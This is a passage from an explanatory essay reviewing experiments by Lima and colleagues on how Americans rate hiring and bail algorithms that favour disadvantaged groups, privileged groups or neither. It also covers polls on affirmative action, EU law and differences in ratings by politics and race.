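A preference may therefore break a tie between similarly qualified people, as long as someone can make exceptions. Weerts and colleagues suggest that an algorithm might comply if an employer treated candidates whose scores differ by no more than 0.05 as equally qualified, preferred the under-represented group among them, and had a person review individual circumstances. A woman with 0.90 might then get the job over a man with 0.92, if a court agreed that such a small difference meant nothing. Cut-offs that differ between groups by enough to equalise selection rates would probably not comply.

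European law more readily allows adjustments that prevent discrimination. The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could change its algorithm to recommend users with dark skin or a non-Dutch background as often as others. The Institute answered that this would not be preferential treatment, and that Breeze had a duty to act.

### Polls on affirmative action

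American polls on affirmative action give very different results depending on the question. In 2021, Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured "affirmative action programs for racial minorities". In 2019, the Pew Research Center asked whether employers should consider only qualifications, even if this meant less diversity, or also consider race and ethnicity to increase diversity. About 74% chose qualifications only. Pew described the practice and its possible trade-off with qualifications, whereas Gallup named only the policy and its beneficiaries.

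Answers to questions about universities vary in the same way. In spring 2023, Pew found that 50% disapproved of selective colleges considering race and ethnicity to increase diversity, and 33% approved. In May 2023, an AP-NORC poll found that 63% thought the Supreme Court should not stop colleges from considering race, though about two thirds of the poll's respondents said race should matter little or not at all in admissions. These answers are compatible because a person can dislike a practice without wanting a court to ban it. After the Court ruled against the practice, Gallup found that 68% called the ruling mostly a good thing, as did about half of Black adults.

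None of these comparisons isolates the effect of wording, since the polls also differ in date, sample and subject. But they make it risky to say that the public supports or opposes affirmative action without quoting the question. Support also depends on who answers and who would benefit. Earlier research that Lima and colleagues review found more support among women than men, more among people of colour than White people, and less among conservatives. It also found more support for programmes that help disabled people than for programmes that help some other groups.

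## How people rate the three kinds of algorithm

In the hiring and bail experiments by Lima and colleagues, some participants rated an algorithm that favours disadvantaged groups and others rated one that favours privileged groups, with both described in almost the same words. The experiments can therefore show whether opponents of affirmative action object to favouring disadvantaged groups in particular or to favouring any group at all. Polls on affirmative action usually can't show this, because they rarely include a question about the opposite policy.

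Two of the three views of fair treatment lead to clear predictions. People who think that decisions should ignore group membership should rate the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms about equally, and both well below the fair one. People who think that algorithms may make up for past wrongs should rate the affirmative algorithm about as highly as the fair one, or higher. The third view, that results or mistakes should be equal, gives no definite prediction because the descriptions didn't include selection rates or error rates. The affirmative algorithm's average rating fell between the two predictions in hiring and was close to the first in bail.

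### What participants read and answered

Everyone in the hiring experiment read that the algorithm had learned from several companies' past hiring decisions. About a quarter read nothing about demographic groups, and their ratings serve as a baseline. The rest also read a paragraph about an affirmative, discriminatory or fair algorithm. In the affirmative and discriminatory versions, the algorithm "was found to be prioritizing" one kind of group, and in the fair version it "was found to be treating members of all demographic groups equally".

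Participants in the bail experiment first read a short explanation of bail. The algorithm in this experiment was trained on courts' past decisions and used a defendant's current charges and criminal record to score the risk of reoffending within two years. "Similar" people meant defendants with similar charges and criminal records.

Participants then gave four ratings:

- **Fairness**, from 0 to 6: "How fair is it for job candidates that the algorithm makes recommendations?"
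- **Trust**, from 0 to 6: how far they trusted the algorithm to make good recommendations.
- **Objectivity**, from −3 to 3: the average of four items, such as whether the recommendations were logical and took all the factors into account.
- **Support**, from −3 to 3: how strongly they supported or opposed the algorithm making recommendations.

All four scales have seven points, so a one-point gap is the same fraction of each scale. Before rating the algorithms, some participants rated the fairness of present-day hiring or bail decisions, and some of those also read about past discrimination. Neither step detectably changed how people rated the algorithms, so the figures below average across these groups.

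The participants, recruited through the survey website Prolific, were 39 years old on average. Of them, 67% were White, 14% Black and 9% Asian. Their political views averaged 0.43 on a scale from −2 (conservative) to 2 (liberal).

### Average ratings

The table shows the differences, in points, between the average ratings of the versions. "Basic" is the version that did not mention groups, and "ns" marks differences that were not statistically significant.

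| | Fairness | Trust | Objectivity | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Hiring** | | | | |
| Fair above affirmative | 1.22 | 0.67 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Affirmative above discriminatory | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 1.09 |
| Basic above affirmative | 0.55 | 0.23 (ns) | 0.66 | 0.34 (ns) |
| Basic above discriminatory | 1.44 | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| **Bail** | | | | |
| Fair above affirmative | 1.99 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
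| Affirmative above discriminatory | 0.25 (ns) | 0.33 (ns) | 0.19 (ns) | 0.37 (ns) |
| Basic above affirmative | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Basic above discriminatory | 1.09 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 1.27 |

In hiring, people rated the affirmative algorithm, which favours a disadvantaged group, as fairer than the discriminatory one, which favours a privileged group. Its average fairness rating was 42% of the way from the discriminatory algorithm's rating to the fair algorithm's. In bail decisions it was only 11% of the way, and the data are also consistent with no difference between the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms' ratings.

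The version people read had substantial effects, accounting for 14% to 19% of the variation in the hiring ratings and 16% to 24% in the bail ratings. These percentages are partial eta squared, which sets aside variation due to the other factors in the analysis. Ratings of different versions still overlapped considerably. Ratings of the same version typically differed from their average by about 1.6 points, so if you picked one reader of the fair hiring version and one of the affirmative version at random, the first would give the higher fairness rating only about 70% of the time, counting ties as half.

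In hiring, participants rated the affirmative algorithm less fair and less objective than the basic one, but their trust in it and support for it were not detectably lower. Some people may think such an algorithm is a little unfair to candidates and still be willing to see it used. The discriminatory algorithm scored well over a point lower than the basic one on all four ratings. In bail, both the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms scored lower than the basic one on all four ratings.

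Participants rated the fair algorithm fairer than the basic one, by 0.67 points in hiring and 1.14 in bail. So they did not simply assume that an algorithm treats groups equally when they hadn't been told it does.

Lima and colleagues analysed the hiring and bail experiments separately. The gap was significant in only one of them, which does not by itself prove that the two gaps differ, but they probably do. The affirmative algorithm's lead over the discriminatory one was 0.65 points larger in hiring than in bail, about two and a half times the standard error of that difference, and the other three ratings give similar results. However, participants were not randomly assigned to hiring or bail, and those in the bail experiment were about three years older and 0.21 points more conservative on the political scale. The political difference would explain less than 0.1 of the 0.65 points.

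### Differences by politics, race and gender

In the hiring experiment, the effect of the algorithm's version on each of the four ratings depended on participants' politics (partial eta squared of 0.02 or 0.03). The gap in fairness ratings between the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms grew by 0.42 points with each step towards the liberal end of the five-point political scale.

Liberal and conservative participants disagreed about fairness mostly when rating the discriminatory algorithm. The more liberal participants were, the lower they rated that algorithm on every measure. Liberals also trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more than conservatives did, but they did not rate it detectably fairer. Politics made no detectable difference to ratings of the fair algorithm or the basic one.

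In the bail experiment, the effect of the version did not depend significantly on politics for any of the four ratings. Liberals again rated the discriminatory algorithm more harshly, and the fairness gap grew by 0.28 points per step. The difference between this and the 0.42 in the hiring experiment could easily be due to chance, so these results are poor evidence that politics matters more in hiring than in bail. Liberals also rated bail algorithms slightly less fair overall. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues, 2022) had also found that views of algorithmic fairness differed by politics, although participants from different racial groups agreed on which features a bail algorithm should use.

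Ratings of the bail algorithms varied with participants' race, again with a partial eta squared of 0.02 or 0.03. Participants who were not White rated the affirmative algorithm higher than White participants did, by 0.79 points for fairness, 0.94 for trust, 1.06 for objectivity and 0.94 for support. The two groups' ratings of the other versions did not differ detectably.

In hiring, none of the racial differences was significant. For trust and objectivity, the racial difference over the affirmative algorithm seems to be smaller in hiring than in bail, since it was almost exactly zero in hiring and about one point in bail. For fairness and support, the hiring differences were 0.26 and 0.49 points in the same direction as in bail, and the data are too noisy to show that they were smaller than the bail differences.

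Lima and colleagues also looked at smaller groups within the crude category "not White" and found that Asian participants' views of the affirmative algorithm were closer to those of Black participants than to those of White participants. But the 172 Black and 107 Asian participants were spread over two experiments with four versions each, so each version had about 21 Black and 13 Asian participants. Averages from so few people could easily change in a new sample.

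The effect of the algorithm's version did not depend significantly on gender in either experiment, which is a little surprising because women have supported affirmative action more than men in earlier research. The largest gender differences in hiring were over the fair algorithm, which men rated 0.65 points fairer than everyone else did and trusted 0.79 points more. This could well be noise, since the overall test was not significant, but Utz, at the University of Tübingen, found something similar in both of her online experiments. She expected men and women to disagree about an algorithm that favoured men, but they differed over the unbiased one instead.

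The null results deserve some caution. Lima and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an interaction with a partial eta squared of 0.04. The political and racial effects they detected were smaller than that, and they could easily have missed slightly weaker ones.

### Do liberals and racial minorities rate affirmative algorithms as highly as fair ones?

According to the study's abstract, they do, and conservatives and White participants rate affirmative algorithms as negatively as discriminatory ones. The claim about liberals refers to hiring, and the claim about racial minorities refers to bail. Neither of these two claims matches the study's own tables, at least for fairness.

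The tables don't compare the affirmative and fair algorithms among liberals alone, but they contain enough to estimate that gap. In the hiring experiment as a whole, the fair algorithm led by 1.216 points. The lead shrank by 0.037 points for each step towards the liberal end of the scale. The average position in the hiring sample was about 0.54, which follows from the overall average of 0.43 and the difference between the two samples. The most liberal participants, at 2, were therefore 1.46 steps from the average, and their estimated gap is

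1.216 − 0.037 × 1.46 ≈ 1.16 points.

For the most conservative participants, the same calculation gives a gap of 1.31 points. So liberals and conservatives both rated the affirmative algorithm more than a point less fair than the fair one, and the gap hardly varied with their politics.

The bail estimate takes one more step. Compared with White participants, non-White participants rated the affirmative algorithm 0.790 points higher and the fair one 0.115 points lower, so the gap between the two algorithms was 0.905 points smaller among them. The gap for everyone was 1.990. If 67% of the bail sample was White, as in the two experiments combined, the gap among non-White participants was

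1.990 − 0.67 × 0.905 ≈ 1.38 points,

and the gap among White participants was about 2.29. The next table applies the same two calculations to the other ratings. All of its entries are estimates of how far the fair algorithm led the affirmative one.

| | Most liberal (hiring) | Most conservative (hiring) | Non-White (bail) | White (bail) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | 1.16 | 1.31 | 1.38 | 2.29 |
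| Trust | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.79 |
| Objectivity | 0.92 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.97 |
| Support | 0.73 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 2.07 |

These estimates are rough because the first two columns assume that ratings change in a straight line with politics, and the last two assume that each version had the same share of White readers. Sampling error also gives the fairness gap a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.7 among the most liberal participants, and about 0.8 to 2.0 among non-White participants, of whom only about 50 read each version. Both intervals are well above zero. The abstract's claim is easiest to defend for liberals' trust, where the interval just reaches zero. Lima and colleagues have posted their data online, so anyone can replace these estimates with exact averages.

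I suspect the claim comes from a different test. In the tables, the slopes relating politics to ratings are similar for the affirmative and fair algorithms.

There is a gap between the two algorithms, and it stays about the same across the political spectrum. Non-White participants rated the affirmative bail algorithm higher than White participants did, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

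The claim about conservatives and White participants has better support. Among the most conservative participants in hiring, the affirmative algorithm's estimated fairness rating was 0.16 points below the discriminatory one's (interval about −0.9 to 0.6). Among White participants in bail, it was 0.15 points below (interval about −0.6 to 0.3). Both results are consistent with no difference, although the interval for conservatives is wide. The claim quickly becomes weaker towards the political centre. By the same calculation, people who called themselves somewhat conservative rated the affirmative hiring algorithm 0.26 points above the discriminatory one, and moderates rated it 0.67 points above.

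Liberals and non-White participants did rate the affirmative algorithm as fairer than the discriminatory one, by an estimated 1.5 points among the most liberal participants in hiring and 1.1 points among non-White participants in bail. The average gap in bail is small because White participants did not distinguish between the two preferences. Strict group-blindness describes the average answers of White participants in bail and of the most conservative participants in hiring quite well. The view that algorithms may favour groups wronged in the past predicts the direction of the other groups' answers, but those groups still rated the affirmative algorithm lower for having a preference at all.

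Each participant rated only one version, so the averages don't show how any one person would compare them. Even when conservatives give the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms the same average rating, some might prefer the first and others the second. Researchers could test this by showing everyone both versions, though seeing them side by side might also push people to be consistent.

### A preference that somebody discovered

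Employers who practise affirmative action usually decide to do so and give a reason, but the vignettes don't describe anyone making a decision. A journalist might use the phrase "was found to be prioritizing" to report a fault. In the fair version, "was found to be" sounds more as if the algorithm has passed an inspection.

The description of the affirmative algorithm is also odd. Participants read that it had learned from past human decisions, but that it favoured the people those decisions had treated badly. An algorithm that learned from biased decisions would normally repeat the bias, as the discriminatory version does. A careful reader might conclude that the affirmative algorithm was malfunctioning or that somebody had secretly adjusted it, and either thought could lower ratings of objectivity and trust.

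It is hard to say how a deliberate policy would have changed the results. A stated reason, such as repairing the damage from an employer's own past discrimination, might raise the affirmative algorithm's ratings, but a deliberate choice also gives opponents someone to blame. A deliberate preference for privileged groups would presumably look even worse than an accidental one, so the gap between the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms might widen either way. Reasons affect how people judge human employers. Kuhn and Osaki (2022), in *When is Discrimination Unfair?*, found that people took account of the quality of the information behind a race-based hiring decision. For algorithms, Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, study moral reactions to an organisation that chooses between maximising accuracy at the expense of fairness and putting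 fairness first. Nobody seems to have tested reactions to the same affirmative algorithm while varying only whether its preference was accidental or chosen.

The vignettes also leave out the size of the preference. "More likely to recommend" could mean that the algorithm favours the applicant from the marginalised group only to break ties, or that it nearly always picks that applicant. In the worked example with groups A and B, lowering the cut-off for B admitted 12 more applicants, and a reader could judge whether that was too many, but participants had to guess the size of the effect. People who imagined a tie-breaker may have rated the same description differently from people who imagined a quota.

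Participants also had to guess which groups the algorithm favoured. Lima and colleagues left the groups unnamed on purpose, partly to see which ones came to mind and partly because people tend to resist information that portrays their own group as privileged. A low rating could therefore come from someone who opposes all group preferences, or from someone who would accept a preference for disabled applicants but was thinking of a different group.

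### Why bail might differ from hiring

The objection that a similar applicant loses the job applies to hiring but not to bail. Bail has no fixed number of places, so releasing one defendant doesn't keep another in jail. If this were the main reason people opposed the affirmative algorithm, they should have tolerated it more in bail than in hiring. They tolerated it less, which counts against that explanation, although the two settings differ in many other ways.

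Lima and colleagues suggest that competition may have had the opposite effect. When candidates compete, liberal participants may have felt that history gives some groups a claim to priority. Whether a defendant commits another crime may seem to depend more on the individual, so a group's history may seem less relevant. They also point out that a mistaken release can harm a victim who had no part in the decision, while a mistaken interview mostly harms the employer and a better candidate.

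The second suggestion seems more plausible the more participants read "similar charges and criminal records" as "similar risk". If they read it that way, the affirmative bail algorithm either releases people it would otherwise have considered too dangerous or detains some people from other groups who are no more dangerous. Interviewing a qualified applicant because of a group preference does not cause that kind of harm. Neither suggestion has been tested directly. A useful test would compare two decisions that pose equally little danger to others, one competitive, such as awarding a scholarship, and one non-competitive, such as granting a fee waiver available to everyone eligible.

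American arguments about injustice in criminal justice centre on race, whereas arguments about hiring also involve sex, sexual orientation and other characteristics. Lima and colleagues think this is why participants' own race mattered in bail decisions. It would also explain why non-White participants distinguished so clearly between the two preferences in those decisions, but not why White participants didn't.

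### Experiments that name the groups

In another hiring experiment, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, told 716 Americans, roughly half of them White, about an algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified White applicants. On scales from −3 to 3, participants on average rated the fairness of the outcomes −1.41, the fairness of the process −1.28, respectful treatment −1.33 and their trust −1.40. So people condemn a discriminatory algorithm when they know exactly whom it harms. Among participants who had read nothing about past injustice, White and non-White people differed detectably only on the fairness of the process, which White participants rated somewhat higher. That matches the broad racial agreement about discriminatory algorithms in the two main experiments.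 But no version of the algorithm scored White applicants lower, so this experiment can't show whether naming the groups changes how people compare the two preferences.

Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to that comparison. They asked 604 Americans to think of a friend of a different race but the same gender, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine short scenarios in which an automated system treated the two differently, for example by offering one a loan at a higher interest rate. For some participants the system disadvantaged them, and for others it disadvantaged the friend. People of colour rated the system as less fair and less trustworthy when it disadvantaged them, whereas white participants gave lower ratings when it disadvantaged the friend.

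White participants in that experiment evidently cared about the direction of the bias, whereas those in the bail experiment gave the two preferences about the same rating. Results for people of colour were consistent across the two studies. White participants' responses may have differed because thinking of an actual friend makes the harm easier to see than a phrase like "historically marginalized groups" does. They may also have been trying to be polite, since complaining on one's own behalf about a friend's good luck can look petty. Or the difference may come from the setting, because none of the nine scenarios was a bail decision.

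There is also some support for affirmative preferences in lending. In an experiment on loan decisions, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020) varied whether participants saw the applicants' race or gender and concluded that their results supported the principle of affirmative action.

No one appears to have directly replicated the hiring and bail experiments or run a version of them outside the United States. Their sample also leaned liberal. In the main hiring result, the affirmative algorithm's estimated lead over the discriminatory one was 0.90 points, but it was 0.67 among participants at the midpoint of the political scale, so a more politically balanced American sample would probably show a smaller gap. European participants would be an interesting comparison because EU law already permits some tie-breaking preferences in hiring.

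## Who counts as disadvantaged, and whether learning about injustice changes views

Lima and colleagues think participants in the hiring and bail experiments disagreed about affirmative algorithms partly because they disagreed about who, if anyone, has been marginalised. On their account, people who believe some groups have been marginalised see an affirmative algorithm as a remedy, while others see it as another discriminatory algorithm. If so, learning about past injustice should change some people's ratings. Lima and colleagues tested this in both experiments, and again in their experiment on an algorithm biased against Black applicants.

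### The theory of perceived vulnerability

The explanation comes from moral psychology. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) argues that people judge acts by comparing them with a mental template of harm, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. The more closely an act matches the template, the more wrong it seems. *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions* (Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues) gives two extreme cases. A CEO who burns a child alive fits the template perfectly, while a teething baby who bites a champion fighter's calloused hand hardly fits it at all.

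People can share this template and still disagree, because they perceive harm differently. *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (Gray and Pratt, 2025) explains moral differences between cultures and between political camps this way. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues) tested the explanation for political differences in twelve studies, asking people how vulnerable various targets are to harm and mistreatment. The targets fell into four clusters: the environment, the "Othered" (such as immigrants), the powerful (such as CEOs) and the divine (such as the Bible). Liberals saw a wider gap between the most and least vulnerable than conservatives did.

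It is less clear how small a gap in vulnerability conservatives see between these targets. Manne (2026) writes in *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views*, a University at Buffalo summary, that conservatives view them all as equally vulnerable. That seems too strong, since Womick says in PsyPost's *new psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* that extreme conservatives, like extreme liberals, considered transgender people and immigrants more vulnerable than police officers and CEOs. The two sides disagreed about how large the gap was.

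The main rival is moral foundations theory, which holds that liberals and conservatives start from different values, with liberals caring mostly about harm and fairness and conservatives also giving weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Womick and colleagues think both sides start from the same value but apply it to different victims. They report that assumptions about vulnerability usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than moral foundations did. In the earlier version of the work, covering eight of the studies, all the participants were American and most samples were not nationally representative.

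Suppose two similar applicants are competing for one interview. Under the theory, someone who thinks the applicant from the marginalised group is much more vulnerable should consider the discriminatory algorithm a serious wrong and the affirmative one a mild wrong or none. Someone who thinks the applicants are about equally vulnerable should object to both algorithms equally. As predicted, the most conservative participants in the hiring experiment rated the two algorithms about equally fair, and liberals judged the discriminatory algorithm more harshly than conservatives did. Liberals should also have rated the affirmative algorithm as fairer than conservatives did, but that difference was too small to detect.

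### Whom participants named as marginalised

After reading about an algorithm, participants in both experiments described in their own words which groups in their country the phrase "historically marginalized groups" brought to mind. The first author sorted the answers alone, so it is unknown whether another person would have sorted them the same way. The table shows the groups that more than 10% of participants mentioned. The last two columns show how the odds of mentioning a group changed with each step towards the liberal end of the five-point political scale, and "ns" again means not statistically significant.

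| Group mentioned | Both experiments | Hiring | Bail | Odds ratio per step, hiring | Odds ratio per step, bail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racial and ethnic groups | 81.6% | 79% | 84% | 1.59 | 1.53 |
| Women or men | 23.1% | 31% | 15% | 1.51 | 1.56 |
| People on low incomes | 15.6% | 10% | 21% | 0.94 (ns) | 0.98 (ns) |
| LGBTQ+ people | 12.8% | 15% | 10% | 2.11 | 1.54 |

Fewer people mentioned immigrants (8.9%), disabled people (5.4%) or religious groups (2.3%). Few participants therefore seem to have been thinking of disabled people, who are more popular beneficiaries of affirmative action than some other groups.

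The question was about the whole country, but participants mentioned women or men about twice as often in the hiring experiment as in the bail experiment, and people on low incomes about half as often. So readers of the two vignettes probably imagined different beneficiaries, which may partly explain why they rated the affirmative algorithm differently.

The odds ratios come from logistic regressions, which also took account of race, gender and the version that each participant read. For racial groups in hiring, the coefficient for politics was 0.461, and

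e^0.461 ≈ 1.59.

Each step towards the liberal end multiplied the odds of mentioning a racial group by 1.59. For example, if 79% of people at one point on the scale mention a racial group, the odds are about 3.8 to 1. One step further in the liberal direction raises the odds to about 6 to 1, or 86%. The share estimated by the regression rises from roughly 60% among the most conservative participants to roughly 90% among the most liberal.

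Lima and colleagues write that liberals in the hiring experiment were also more likely to mention low-income groups, but their regression shows no such difference. Of the four groups, poor people were the only one that conservatives mentioned about as often as liberals did. An algorithm that favoured applicants from poor families might therefore be less politically divisive, though neither experiment tested one.

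White participants in the bail experiment had 45% lower odds of mentioning a racial group than other participants did. In the hiring experiment, participants' race made no detectable difference to these odds. Participants other than men (mostly women) had about three times men's odds both of mentioning women or men and of mentioning LGBTQ+ people in the hiring experiment. In the bail experiment, they had nearly twice men's odds of mentioning women or men, with no detectable difference for LGBTQ+ people.

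### Do these beliefs explain the ratings?

Lima and colleagues argue that people's views about who is disadvantaged are related to their views of affirmative algorithms, because both varied in similar ways with participants' politics and race. Liberals mentioned more disadvantaged groups and were more favourable to the affirmative hiring algorithm, at least in trust and support. In the bail experiment, non-White participants were more likely to mention racial groups and rated the affirmative algorithm higher. Neither racial difference was significant in the hiring experiment.

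This suggests a link, but the paper doesn't test it directly. It uses people's politics, race and gender to predict which groups they mention and, separately, their ratings. It does not report whether people who mentioned a group rated the affirmative algorithm higher than people with the same politics who didn't. Being liberal could lead people both to mention more groups and to like affirmative algorithms, without the first causing the second.

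The gender results count against the explanation. Women were much more likely than men to mention women and LGBTQ+ people in the hiring experiment, so they should have rated the affirmative algorithm higher, but their ratings were almost the same as men's.

The racial difference in bail is also too large for the explanation, at least if mentioning a group is the measure of belief. The regression implies that about 89% of non-White participants and 82% of White participants mentioned a racial group, a difference of 7 percentage points. Non-White participants rated the affirmative algorithm 0.79 points fairer. To produce that difference, mentioning a racial group would have to raise a person's rating by about

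0.79 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 11 points,

on a scale that runs from 0 to 6. The same calculation for politics in hiring gives a less absurd but still implausible answer. Between the conservative and liberal ends of the scale, the share mentioning a racial group rises by about 30 percentage points, and the affirmative algorithm's lead over the discriminatory one grows by about 1.7 points. Mentioning a racial group would have to add more than 5 points to that lead. The largest difference between any two versions in either experiment was 2.2 points.

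A defender of the theory can fairly reply that this is a poor measure of belief. The question is worded as if some groups have been marginalised, and respondents name the ones that come to mind. Someone can answer "Black Americans" while thinking that the injustice was small or ended decades ago. If the two political camps differ mainly over how much more vulnerable some groups are, recording which groups people name will miss most of the difference. In a better study, researchers would ask people how disadvantaged each of several groups is today before they read about any algorithm. The researchers could then check whether the answers predict ratings among people with the same politics.

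Even so, the 81.6% figure suggests that much of the dispute is about the remedy. A majority of the most conservative participants in hiring could name a racial group that had been marginalised, yet on average they rated an algorithm favouring marginalised groups no fairer than one favouring privileged groups. A person can consistently believe that employers wronged Black applicants by judging them on their race and conclude that employers should stop judging anyone on their race.

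### Telling people about past injustice

A third of the participants in each experiment read two paragraphs about discrimination before they saw the algorithm. The bail version stated that courts had kept members of marginalised groups in custody while releasing members of privileged groups, and that the effects continue today. These participants then rated the fairness of bail decisions in their country. Another third rated fairness without reading anything first, and the rest did neither.

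Participants already thought bail decisions were unfair, with an average of −0.69 on a general item that ran from −3 to 3. Those who had read about injustice rated them 0.56 points lower than those who hadn't. They also rated the fairness of the process, the fairness of the results and the respect shown to defendants about half a point lower. In hiring, the information lowered only the rating of the process, by 0.29 points. The hiring result is weaker evidence because Lima and colleagues recruited everyone else a week before the people who read the information.

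Lima and colleagues expected the information to make people more favourable to affirmative algorithms, but it had no detectable effect on ratings of any algorithm in either experiment. The bail result is more informative because the information clearly persuaded people that bail decisions were less fair than they had thought, yet it did not detectably increase their support for an algorithm designed to favour the groups that the courts had treated badly.

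However, the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect. Only about 50 people read each combination of information and algorithm, so a half-point change in the affirmative algorithm's rating could have gone undetected. The averages could also hide opposite reactions among White and non-White participants. Lima and colleagues don't report whether the two groups reacted differently to the information in these experiments, but the groups did react differently in their other experiment.

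### An algorithm biased against Black applicants

In that other experiment, Lima and colleagues asked 716 Americans, 372 of them White, about a hiring algorithm that scored Black applicants lower than similarly qualified White ones. Two parts of the text varied, which made six versions in all:

- **Past injustice.** Half of the participants first read that companies had long refused to hire Black applicants while favouring White ones, and that Black people still face difficulties. The other half read nothing about this.
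- **How the algorithm works.** A third read no explanation, a third read that the algorithm learns from past human decisions, and a third also read that it will repeat any bias in those decisions.

Across the whole sample, the information about past injustice made almost no difference. For example, the average rating for the fairness of the outcomes was only about 0.05 points higher with the information than without it. But the information affected some participants differently from others, as the next table shows. All ratings run from −3 to 3.

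| | Non-White, no information | Non-White, information | White, no information | White, information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair outcomes | −1.56 | −1.17 | −1.32 | −1.59 |
| Fair process | −1.46 | −1.08 | −1.11 | −1.47 |
| Respectful treatment | −1.35 | −1.04 | −1.34 | −1.57 |
| Trust | −1.48 | −1.29 | −1.27 | −1.55 |

White participants who read about past injustice judged the algorithm more harshly than White participants who didn't, while non-White participants who read about it judged the algorithm more leniently than those who didn't. Even so, every average stayed at least one point below neutral. The difference between the two groups' reactions was significant on all four measures. The changes within each group are less certain. Among non-White participants, the three fairness ratings changed significantly but trust did not, and among White participants only the rating of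 the process changed significantly.

When given the information, White participants also agreed more strongly that the algorithm should not screen applicants (by about 0.3 points), while non-White participants agreed less strongly (by about 0.35 points).

Black participants became more lenient too, even though the algorithm discriminated against Black applicants. Their rating of the outcomes rose by about 0.3 points, roughly as much as Asian participants' rating did. That figure is imprecise because the two conditions had only 127 Black participants in total.

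The explanations of how the algorithm works had little or no effect on ratings, although people did learn from them. Agreement that algorithms repeat human biases was 0.6 points higher among people who read that algorithms learn from human decisions, and almost 0.8 points higher among those who also read the warning about bias. Neither group, on average, rated this algorithm as less fair or less trustworthy. However, White participants who read the warning rated the outcomes about 0.4 points less fair, and trusted the algorithm about 0.6 points less, than those who read no explanation. Many participants may have worked out for themselves that the algorithm was repeating human bias, since it treated Black applicants in the story the way employers had before.

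### Why the two groups reacted differently

Lima and colleagues did not predict this pattern. They expected White participants either to keep their views or to defend an arrangement that benefited them, as people in dominant groups have done in some earlier research. They consider several explanations after the fact.

Reading about racial injustice may have reminded White participants of it just before they judged the algorithm. It probably didn't teach them that discrimination exists, because those who read the information did not believe in racial injustice significantly more than those who didn't. Belief was already high, averaging 1.91 on a scale that ends at 3. Non-White participants, who are more likely to have experienced discrimination, may have been thinking about it anyway.

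That could explain why White participants became harsher, but not why the others became more lenient. Lima and colleagues suggest that the others did so because the information made human recruiters look worse, and the algorithm better by comparison. They cite earlier research in which people supported medical algorithms more after reading that doctors can be biased. The wording of the paragraphs makes this plausible, because they describe companies "refusing to hire Black job applicants", and an algorithm that gives Black applicants lower scores may seem mild after that. But White participants read the same words, so the comparison must have mattered more to people who could imagine being discriminated against.

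The theory of perceived vulnerability can describe both reactions. White participants may have paid more attention to the victim, and non-White participants to the human agents who had done worse. But because the theory can fit reactions in either direction, these results give it little support. Stronger support would require a study that measures how vulnerable people think Black applicants are and how much they blame human recruiters, and finds that the first changes among White readers and the second among non-White readers.

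White participants may also have wanted to look good to the researchers after reading about White privilege. This is hard to rule out, though it doesn't explain the other half of the pattern. A political imbalance between the groups may also have contributed, because the White participants who read the information described themselves as about 0.3 points more liberal, on a five-point scale, than those who didn't. Lima and colleagues asked most participants about their politics again a month later and found no sign that the information had made people claim to be more liberal. Random assignment had probably put slightly more White liberals in the group that read the information.

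Liberals tend to judge discriminatory algorithms more harshly, so the political imbalance between conditions could explain part of the split, but probably not most of it. The two groups' reactions to the information differed by 0.66 points for the fairness of the outcomes, and by 0.51 points in a model that also accounts for politics and for beliefs about racial injustice and unequal opportunity. For trust, the difference falls from 0.47 to 0.34, which is small enough to leave real doubt. A replication should balance politics as well as race across the conditions, as Lima and colleagues recommend.

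The lack of an average effect in the hiring and bail experiments is compatible with opposite changes among White participants and other participants. If the information had changed White participants' ratings by −0.27 points and other participants' by +0.39, as it did here for the fairness of the outcomes, the average change in a sample that was 67% White would have been only −0.05 points. Whether people react this way to an affirmative algorithm is unknown, because this experiment included only a discriminatory one.

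### Personal stories and facts

The paragraphs about injustice described companies, courts and groups, but no individuals. Lima and colleagues suggest that accounts of personal experience might do more to reduce disagreement about affirmative algorithms, and cite two articles by Kubin and co-authors. The first, *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (2021), found that people respected opponents' moral views more when the opponents supported those views with personal experience. The second, from 2023, paired facts with personal experiences to reduce the dehumanisation of political opponents.

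People can come to respect their opponents without agreeing with them. For example, a conservative who hears from a Black applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejected may think better of people who favour affirmative algorithms but still want the company to use a fair one. So this research gives some reason to expect less hostile arguments, but much less reason to expect higher ratings for affirmative algorithms.

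Womick and colleagues give a more direct reason for optimism. They report that experiments can change people's assumptions about vulnerability, and that their moral judgements change as a result. Goya-Tocchetto, a co-author, told Manne that messages highlighting a target's vulnerability "could meaningfully shift how people judge a given issue". This may not work for affirmative algorithms, because in the bail experiment information changed people's view of an injustice without detectably changing their view of the remedy. An experiment could give some readers statistics about rejected applicants and others one applicant's story, then measure both how vulnerable they think the group is and how they rate an affirmative algorithm.

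Such an experiment should also include a story from the other side, such as that of the White firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, whose exam results New Haven threw out. If stories work by making a particular victim vivid, this one should make people more critical of group preferences.

Lima and colleagues also suggest that designers emphasise the justice of an affirmative algorithm rather than its preference for a group. This might well raise ratings. But many participants objected to the preference itself. If people support the algorithm only because they haven't noticed the preference, that support could disappear as soon as a rejected applicant asks how the scores work.

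## Whether ignoring race or sex is a principle or a means

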